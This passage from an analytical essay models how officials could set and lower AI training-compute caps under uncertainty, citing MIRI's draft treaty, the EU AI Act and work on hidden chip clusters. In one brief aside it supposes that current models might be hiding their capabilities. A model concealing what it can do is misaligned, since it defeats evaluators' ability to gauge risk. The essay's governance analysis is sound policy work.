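When officials set a cap, they won't know exactly how fast methods will improve, let alone whether the gains shrink at smaller scales. How they should deal with this depends on what the cap is for.

A freeze at the current frontier involves one big unknown, G, because tests on existing models can narrow down F\* to within a factor of a few. Suppose officials assume that G is 10. If it is really 50, the best permitted model after three years will have 125 times the effective compute of the reference model. If it is really 2, the best new model will have 1/125 as much as the reference model. Someone who wants to protect jobs might consider these errors about equally bad. If so, officials can reasonably use their best guess for G.

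A cap meant to stay below a danger threshold also depends on a second unknown, F_D. Setting the cap too high could permit a catastrophe, which is worse than losing some benefits by setting it too low. If officials use their median estimates of both F_D and G with no safety margin, a run at the cap has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold.

To hold risk constant, officials have to calculate the safety margin instead of choosing it, which requires knowing how likely each possible value of F_D and G is. A best guess with an error bar is enough if they assume the shape of the distribution.

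### From an accepted risk to a cap

The calculation is easiest in orders of magnitude. Let f(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the cap after t years, D the logarithm of F_D, and A the yearly gain from better methods, so that A = 1 means G = 10. A run at the cap crosses the threshold if F(t) × G^t ≥ F_D. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(t) ≥ D − A t

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the compute a developer needs to reach the threshold at time t. It is uncertain because D and A are uncertain.

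Assume that D follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with median d and standard deviation σ_d, and that A follows one with median g and standard deviation σ_g. Assume also that A is the same every year and that errors in D and A are independent. Then D − A t is also normal, with median d − g t. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is σ_d² + σ_g² t², because multiplying A by t multiplies its variance by t², and the variances of independent quantities add.

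The cap should be at the point that D − A t has only a probability p of falling below:

f(t) = d − g t − z × √(σ_d² + σ_g² t²)

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the median and that point. It is 0.84 for p = 20%, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%.

Anson Ho's best guess for G is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This fits the formula well because the interval, in orders of magnitude, runs from 0.30 to 1.70, which is symmetric around 1. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the median, so σ_g is 0.70 / 1.28, or about 0.55.

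There is no comparable estimate for F_D. For illustration, if d = 27 and σ_d = 1, there is an 80% chance that F_D is between about 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. After three years, the median compute needed to reach the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, and the standard deviation is √(1 + 0.55² × 9), or 1.93 orders of magnitude. A cap with a 5% risk is 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.2 orders of magnitude, below the median, at 10^20.8 FLOP.

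| Years after the start | Cap from medians alone | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Cap with a 5% risk | Safety margin this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 1.00 | 10^25.4 | 44 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 1.14 | 10^24.1 | 75 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 1.49 | 10^22.6 | 280 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 1.93 | 10^20.8 | 1,500 |

The last cap in the table, 10^20.8 operations, would outlaw nearly all serious work on language models, because a single A100 chip at full speed could reach it in less than four weeks.

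The result after three years depends heavily on the accepted risk and on whose interval officials use. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, 20-fold a year with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, gives g = 1.3 and σ_g = 0.78.

| Accepted risk (p) | Cap after three years, G from 2 to 50 | Cap after three years, G from 2 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^19.5 | 10^17.2 |
| 5% | 10^20.8 | 10^18.9 |
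| 20% | 10^22.4 | 10^21.0 |

At a 5% risk, using Scher's numbers lowers the cap by 1.9 orders of magnitude. About half of that reduction comes from the higher central estimate and half from the wider interval. Two officials who agree on the most likely value of G could therefore propose very different caps if one is less sure of it.

### Why uncertainty about the rate takes over

F_D is fixed but unknown, so an error in it makes the cap wrong by the same factor every year. An error in G compounds, so the cap is wrong by a larger factor each year.

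The uncertainties about F_D and G contribute equally to the variance when σ_g t = σ_d, which in this example happens after 1.8 years. By the third year, uncertainty about G accounts for 73% of the variance. Eventually the uncertainty about F_D hardly matters, and the cap falls each year by about g + zσ_g, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. This is a factor of 80, the 95th percentile of G. So to keep the risk at 5% for a long time without learning anything new, officials would end up lowering the cap as if G were at the top of its plausible range.

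Better knowledge of G would therefore help more than better knowledge of F_D. If officials knew for certain that G was 10, the three-year cap could be 34 times higher, compared with only about 3 times higher if they knew for certain that F_D was 10^27. This depends on the made-up σ_d. With σ_d = 2, which may be more realistic given how widely estimates of dangerous compute vary, uncertainty about F_D matters more than uncertainty about G for the first 3.6 years.

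Tadepalli found something similar for a different question, whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute or people. In a simulation with six uncertain inputs, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while learning the other five together would remove 24%. The simulation's pooled estimate of that rate looks too certain because it averages the error bars of four studies but leaves out how far apart the studies are. One study's estimate is less than a tenth of the others. Including that disagreement would make the spread about two and a half times as wide.

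There is also a well-tested reason to expect errors to grow like this. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took historical costs for 53 technologies, such as transistors, solar panels and plastics. They pretended to be at various dates in the past, fitted a trend to the preceding few years, and checked how wrong the resulting forecasts were. If the trend comes from m years of changes, their simplest model says that the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

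τ + τ² / m

The second term comes from error in the estimated rate, and is the σ_g² t² in the formula for the cap. It becomes the larger of the two once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. Most studies of catch-up progress cover only two or three years, so a cap for 2030 based on them is well past that point.

The formula for the cap leaves out the first term, which comes from random good and bad years whose effects accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that these yearly shocks are larger for technologies that improve faster. Their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of 2.3 a year, far less than tenfold, so applying their result to AI means extrapolating well beyond their data. Extended that far, their two fitted curves imply shocks with a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.8 orders of magnitude, which would lower the three-year cap from 10^20.8 to 10^20.6 or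 10^20.1.

### The three goals side by side

Throughout the next table, F\* is 10^26, the median F_D is 10^27, the median G is 10, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.55. The danger-threshold cap has no safety margin. A margin of 10 would make it identical to the freeze.

| | Hold capability constant | Stay below a danger threshold | Hold risk constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials need | F\* and a best guess of G | Best guesses of F_D and G, and a margin m | The distributions of F_D and G, and a risk level p |
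| Logarithm of the cap | log F\* − g t | d − log m − g t | d − g t − z√(σ_d² + σ_g² t²) |
| Cap at the start | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^25.4 |
| Cap after one year | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^24.1 |
| Cap after two years | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^22.6 |
| Cap after three years | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^20.8 |
| Chance that a run at the cap crosses the threshold, at the start | 16% | 50% | 5% |
| The same chance after three years | 30% | 50% | 5% |

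The margin has to grow over time to keep the risk of crossing the threshold constant. If it stays at 10, the risk rises from 16% to 30% in three years, and if it stays at 100, the risk rises from 2% to 15%.

A low fixed cap, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, becomes risky much sooner than the date calculated from the medians. In this example, the largest permitted run has a 4% chance of crossing the threshold after one year, 25% after two, and 50% after three, when the margin runs out in the earlier calculation. If the highest acceptable chance is 5%, the cap has to start falling after about 13 months. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give uncertainty about the dangerous scale of training as a reason to start with a low cap. Uncertainty about G is a reason to start lowering it early as well.

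If methods improve exactly as expected, a cap that holds risk constant also forces each year's new models to be worse than the last. The effective compute of the best permitted run falls from 10^25.4 to 10^23.8 over three years, even though the danger hasn't grown. The cap falls this fast because officials at the start know less about the third year than about the first, and fresh measurements would let them undo much of the drop.

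A bell curve also ignores evidence from existing models. The illustrative distribution gives a 16% chance that F_D is below 10^26, which would mean today's best methods could already produce a dangerous model with the compute of a current frontier run. Someone sure this is false can cut off that part of the distribution, which raises the starting cap for a 5% risk from 10^25.4 to 10^26.2. That confidence would be misplaced if current models were hiding what they can do.

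### Sudden jumps

We have assumed so far that methods improve by the same factor every year, but a single discovery can deliver a large gain at once. The best-known case is the Transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its contribution by comparing 103 Transformers with 127 models of other designs. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and date, and allowed Transformers a lower loss than the formula would otherwise predict. They calculated that the older designs would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That was nearly two years of progress at the pace of the time, but would be only about ten months' worth if G is now 10.

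*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies a much bigger gain. Its revised version estimates that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 scale, which is 72% of all the progress it measured in orders of magnitude. But the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the gain would have been smaller when the design was new and training runs used less compute. Much of it presumably arrived gradually as developers scaled up.

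The table shows what would happen if jumps of these two sizes came on top of normal progress and officials kept the cap they had set for a 5% risk.

| Size of the jump | Chance of crossing the threshold if the jump comes right after the start | The same chance if it comes just before the end of year three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 7.2-fold | 22% | 11% |
| 352-fold | 82% | 37% |

A jump does less damage later because by then the margin has grown to 1,500.

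To account for jumps when setting the cap, officials need to guess how often they happen. If there is a 10% chance each year of a 7.2-fold jump, the risk after three years is 7% instead of 5%, and returning it to 5% requires a cap 2.2 times lower, which is a small correction compared with the other uncertainties. If the jumps are 352-fold, the risk is 15%, and the cap has to be about 40 times lower.

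These figures probably overstate the problem, because the studies behind Ho's interval cover periods that included breakthroughs, so the estimated G already includes the average effect of jumps. The formula mainly leaves out their timing. Farmer and Lafond also found that breaks in a trend happen but aren't large and common enough to make forecasts useless. But many of the technologies they studied are chemicals and other industrial products, and a software idea can spread faster than a new chemical plant.

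Ho and colleagues looked for such a break in their 2024 data by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster afterward in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and too little data to rule out a weaker one.

A more recent change is harder to dismiss. The losses that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to two straight lines fitted by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. Bigger training runs could explain part of this. But if the yearly gain from methods doubled from one order of magnitude to two, a three-year cap set for a 5% risk would have a 43% chance of being too high. The formula assigns only a 3% chance to a gain that large.

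A cap could itself cause jumps by creating the overhang of unused methods that Larsen and colleagues worry about. If officials estimate G from published models, they will miss the methods that companies keep secret. At G = 10, a year of hidden progress released all at once would be a tenfold jump, slightly bigger than the Transformer's 7.2. Larsen and colleagues don't think this makes a limit a bad idea, since the time it gains may be worth more than the time lost to faster progress later. But the risk of such jumps is a reason for officials to demand access to unpublished methods.

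### Errors that go together

The formula also assumes that an error in F_D says nothing about the error in G. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

σ_d² + σ_g² t² − 2ρ σ_d σ_g t

A positive correlation raises the cap, because when methods improve faster than expected, the threshold also tends to be further away. With ρ = 0.5, the three-year cap for a 5% risk is 10^21.6 FLOP instead of 10^20.8. With ρ = −0.5, it is 10^20.2, about 28 times lower than with ρ = 0.5.

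The correlation between F_D and G could plausibly be positive or negative. It will be positive for someone who derives F_D from a forecast date. The earlier estimate from Kokotajlo's forecast was F_D = 10^26 × G^2, which assumes that better methods alone would make 10^26 FLOP enough to reach the threshold in two years. If officials estimate F_D this way, the compute needed after two years is 10^26 FLOP for any G, so their uncertainty about G cancels out at that date and only uncertainty about the forecast remains.

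Secrecy has the opposite effect. If companies have much better methods than outsiders realize, then reaching the threshold today takes less compute than expected (F_D is lower), and the compute needed has probably been falling faster than public data suggest (G is higher). This case seems more worrying, because officials are most likely to face it when companies are hiding something. The safest approach is to estimate directly how much compute would be dangerous at a given date, with its own error bar, rather than combine F_D and G, whose errors may be related.

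### Fat tails

A normal distribution makes extreme values very rare, so it may describe G poorly, since the error bars in Ho's collection of studies run from about 1.1 to 300. With g = 1 and σ_g = 0.55, the distribution gives less than a 0.5% chance that G exceeds 300. It also gives a 3% chance that G is below 1, which is implausible because it would mean that methods get worse each year.

When a forecaster has to estimate the size of the errors from a few data points, the standard choice is Student's t distribution, which gives more probability to extreme values. Farmer and Lafond use it for this reason, though they found little evidence that the underlying shocks have fat tails. Suppose the combined error in the compute needed follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which corresponds to five data points, and with the same 80% interval as before.

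| Accepted risk | Cap after three years, normal | Cap after three years, Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10^22.4 | 10^22.5 |
| 5% | 10^20.8 | 10^20.6 |
| 1% | 10^19.5 | 10^18.0 |

If the goal allows a risk of 5% or more, the shape of the curve hardly affects the cap. At 1%, the choice of curve changes the cap by a factor of more than 30, and nobody has enough data to say which curve is right. A cap set for very low risk therefore depends mostly on an assumption about events too rare to appear in the evidence.

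### Risk at each date and risk over the whole period

The formula keeps the risk at p on each date, but not over the whole agreement. A run at the cap may cross the threshold in the first month if F_D is unexpectedly low, or only in the third year if G is unexpectedly high. These cases only partly overlap, so the chance that at least one happens is higher than p.

If developers train at the cap throughout, the chance that some run crosses the threshold within T years is

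p + (θ / 2π) × e^(−z²/2), where θ = arctan(σ_g T / σ_d)

with the angle θ in radians. For the example it comes to about 9% over three years. Three independent yearly risks of 5% would add up to 14%. The total is lower here because the same two unknowns determine the outcome every year, so a cap that was safe last year is probably still safe. However long the agreement lasts, the total never exceeds about 11%.

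To keep the total risk over three years at 5%, officials can accept a risk of only about 2.6% at each date. The cap is then 10^25.1 at the start and 10^20.2 after three years, about half and a quarter of the earlier figures, respectively. If sudden jumps can happen, the total risk has no such upper limit, because each year brings a new chance of one. A long agreement therefore needs a larger margin than a short one.

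### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The choice of p depends on how much people value the benefits of better AI and how bad they think crossing the threshold would be, so nobody can calculate the right p from data about AI. Lowering p from 20% to 1% divides the starting cap by about 30 and the three-year cap by about 730.

Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They note that societies take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives. But p is the chance of crossing the threshold, which may not lead to extinction. If half of all crossings led to extinction, and people would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction, p would be 0.2%. With the illustrative numbers, the cap would start at 10^24.1, close to MIRI's 10^24, and fall to 10^18.4 after three years.

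Copying a risk standard from another industry leads to absurd results. The British nuclear regulator considers a one-in-a-million risk broadly acceptable. Setting p to that value would give a cap of 10^22.2 at the start and 10^14.8 after three years. With p that small, the cap depends on the far tail of a bell curve chosen for convenience.

The right p also depends on which threshold the cap protects. People might accept a 20% chance that a permitted model turns out to be a good hacker but not a 1% chance that it turns out to be a superintelligence. The right p depends, too, on what would happen without an agreement. If a government believes an uncontrolled race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and its main rival will sign only a loose cap, accepting a p of 20% could greatly reduce the total risk. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% would have little reason to sign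 the same deal.

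## Correcting the cap in use, and where it becomes unenforceable

The cap that held risk constant in the last section fell so far partly because officials had to set it years in advance. An agreement could instead let an agency measure progress and adjust the cap as it learns more. But the cap still has to fall as methods improve, and eventually it falls so low that inspectors can't detect the training runs it forbids.

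### What the agency has to measure

To hold frontier capability constant, the agency gives the best models trained under the cap the same tests it gave the reference model. Suppose officials estimate that F\* is 10^26 FLOP and G is 10, so the cap after one year is 10^25 FLOP. If a developer then matches the reference model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, either G was higher than 10 or F\* was lower than 10^26. Either way, the cap has to drop by at least half. The agency learns this only when somebody can already beat the reference model, but under a freeze a slightly better model does limited harm.

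An agency that wants to keep AI below a danger threshold has to look for signs of approach before anyone crosses it, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. Barnett warns that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and that governments may recognize the threshold only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early. He would require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and he suggests permanent on-site inspectors, like those at US nuclear plants.

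Holding risk constant requires all of this information, plus estimates of how many actors have capable models and how well society can defend itself. Tests of a new model don't measure either of these, so the agency will probably notice changes in risk later than changes in capability.

### MIRI's procedure

Scher and colleagues build measurement into their draft treaty. Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first show a technical agency all the training code and data, with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training, pause the run if something looks worrying, and test the finished model to help it decide whether to change the limits. It would also track new prompting methods, since these can make an old model more capable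 without any further training.

Monitored runs may use only methods on an approved list, which covers algorithms and data preparation. MIRI would treat any method newer than the agreement as evidence of illegal research. The monitored runs therefore show only how much people can get out of approved methods. Someone with a better, forbidden method has a strong reason to stay below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks. To learn how much compute a dangerous model needs, the agency would probably have to test forbidden methods itself.

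If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can change the limits immediately. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

This works well for an emergency, but less well for steady progress. The draft does not lower the cap automatically, so if the two countries disagree, the cap stays where it is and allows more capable AI as methods improve. If the cap fell on a schedule by default, it would keep falling during a disagreement, and a country that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade the other. The draft also requires a conference every three years to review the whole agreement, an interval that Scher and colleagues say may be too long.

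### The EU's power to change its threshold

The European Union already has a legal power to revise a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure by a delegated act, which doesn't require the full process for a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this as an example of how regulators could revise a threshold quickly. The law mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the law contains no formula for doing so.

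As of July 27, 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold from 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member countries on its plans that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

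France and Germany had been pushing for a higher threshold, to spare their companies the extra duties. Raising it is reasonable for a rule meant to identify the most advanced models of the day. A cap on capability has to be lowered, against the interests of the same companies, so officials would probably face even more pressure not to change it. By April 2026, the EU's figure reflected technology that was two and a half years old. A cap left unchanged for that long would be 16 times too high at G = 3 and 316 times too high at G = 10.

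### What delay costs

If the cap stays the same between reviews, the effective compute of the largest permitted run grows by a factor of G^T over T years.

| Time without a change | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| One year | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Three years | 27 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

The cap has to start lower by the same factor to be low enough on the last day of the interval. If officials review it every six months, G is 10, and the formula gives 10^24 FLOP for the first day, they should set it at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who wants a freeze and considers errors in either direction equally bad could choose 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.8 times too low at first and 1.8 times too high at the end.

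The cap must also allow for the time it takes to set it. If officials need six months to test models and agree on a cap, which then stays in place for a year, their measurements are eighteen months old by the end. At G = 10, the cap has to allow for a 32-fold improvement since the tests, rather than the tenfold improvement over the year it is in force.

A cap that fell every month on a published schedule would mostly avoid this problem, and reviews would only have to correct the rate. If the schedule assumes G is 10 but G is really 20, the cap would be 1.4 times as high as it should be after six months, compared with 4.5 times for a cap that hadn't moved.

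### How yearly measurement helps

Uncertainty about G grows with the time since progress was last measured. In the last section's example, a cap that held risk at 5% needed a safety margin of 75 after one year and 1,500 after three. If officials measure every year how much methods have improved, they never have to predict more than a year ahead, and the margin can stay at 75.

If methods then improve tenfold a year as expected, the cap after three years is 10^22.1 FLOP, about 20 times higher than without the measurements. The measurements don't have to be very precise, because a typical error of a factor of three only raises the required margin to about 110.

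Measuring G doesn't reduce the uncertainty about F_D, however, and that uncertainty alone requires a margin of 44. The calculation also assumes that officials see all progress. If a company hides a better method, or a researcher develops one illegally, the measured G will be too low and the cap too high.

### The monitoring floor

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking newly made ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the cap falls, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder, because a smaller training run fits in a smaller building.

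The table combines their description of each size of site with training times based on MIRI's assumptions about the H100 (8-bit arithmetic at half its full speed).

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | How the site looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 17 minutes | Draws 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment, unusual for a building its size |
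| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | Has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 4 months | 28 hours | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | 7 days | Legal outside monitored sites under MIRI's draft |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still find most sites with 10,000 chips, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Even a site with 100,000 chips could go undetected if its owner is hiding it. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

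Better methods move training from the top of this table toward the bottom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at G = 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. A government trying to detect that training run would have had to look for a conspicuous industrial site in 2022, but for something like a hospital in 2024.

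A cap that falls from 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^22 after 4.2 years at G = 3, 2 years at G = 10 and 1.5 years at G = 20. Anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could then break the cap in a week. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even clusters of that size.

Someone willing to train for longer could break the cap earlier. In a year, 16 H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cap falls below that after eight months at G = 3 or less than four months at G = 10. Ten such clusters connected over the internet could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, if distributed training methods are good enough. The monitoring floor is therefore a range that depends on how long people are willing to train and how many small clusters they can combine.

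Scher and colleagues would let officials lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, for example to 8 H100s. But each halving offsets only 7.6 months of progress at G = 3 and 3.6 months at G = 10, and it requires inspectors to find even smaller clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic of distributed training, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

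A commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to build superintelligence. The commenter argues that the plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low, because doing so would be very impractical. This is a strong objection to relying on the cap alone.

### What the floor means for each goal

A higher starting cap takes longer to reach 10^22 FLOP:

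| Starting cap | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's limit) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^26 (a freeze at today's frontier) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| 10^27 (the illustrative danger threshold, with no margin) | 10.5 years | 5 years | 3.8 years |

A freeze could still work despite some violations below the floor, at least if the aim is to protect jobs. A company that secretly trained a better model couldn't openly sell it, and serving millions of customers takes large data centers that inspectors already watch.

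One violation could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but a model can break the cap without reaching the danger threshold. If the cap includes a safety margin of m, the compute needed for a dangerous model reaches the floor log(m) / log(G) years after the cap does. With a margin of 10 and G = 10, that is one year. MIRI's cap of 10^24 has a margin of 1,000 if F_D is 10^27, so at the same G, small clusters could break the cap for three years before they could produce a dangerous model.

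Lowering the cap further can't postpone the date when a small cluster can train a dangerous model. With an F_D of 10^27 and G = 10, that date is five years away whether the cap starts at 10^24 or 10^26. Only slower progress or better detection would help. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model.

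A cap that holds risk at 5% falls to 10^22 FLOP after about 2.3 years in the earlier example, or about three years with yearly measurements. By then the formula also leaves out the important risk from violators, whose potential number jumps because many more people can afford a small cluster than a data center. Lowering the cap further doesn't restrain people who ignore it, so officials would have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as better defenses.

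### Restricting research to slow the fall

MIRI proposes slowing the progress that forces the cap down. Its draft treaty restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

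They also want to restrict research because an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute, in which case even a very low cap could fail to prevent dangerous training.

A research ban would have to be very effective to keep the cap enforceable for decades, which is how long they think a halt might need to last. If a ban reduced G from 10 to 2, a cap falling from 10^24 would reach 10^22 after 6.6 years instead of two. For the cap to stay above 10^22 for twenty years, G could average no more than 1.26. If only the compute needed for dangerous training had to stay above 10^22 for that long, G could be as high as 1.8, assuming F_D is 10^27.

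Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve either figure. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. A falling cap might last a few years without them if inspectors could find nearly all the large clusters, but it is very unlikely to last decades.

Restricting research would have considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial and normally a bad idea. US law already treats some nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Monitoring researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow rules and transparency would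 reduce the danger of abuse.

Deciding which research to ban would also be difficult. A better way to train a model for drug discovery might work just as well for a general-purpose model, and safety researchers often develop new training methods. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would hardly affect other fields, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI.

Barnett points out that researchers might evade a ban by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programs. An unconventional approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers, which intelligence agencies could easily miss.

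The biggest problem is that AI can increasingly do the research itself. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to advance AI research much. By METR's estimate, AI is now the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic. To be effective today, a ban would probably have to cover what people ask their models to do. Scher and colleagues don't know how hard this would be to monitor, and warn that it could become impossible as models improve.

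Governments could also try to raise the monitoring floor. If they tracked every new chip, hidden clusters would shrink because they couldn't replace their chips, which typically stay in use for only a few years. But if hidden clusters lost 90% of their computing power every five years, that would offset only a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in methods. Unless research restrictions brought G down to about 1.6, the compute needed for dangerous training would still fall faster than the hidden chips wore out.
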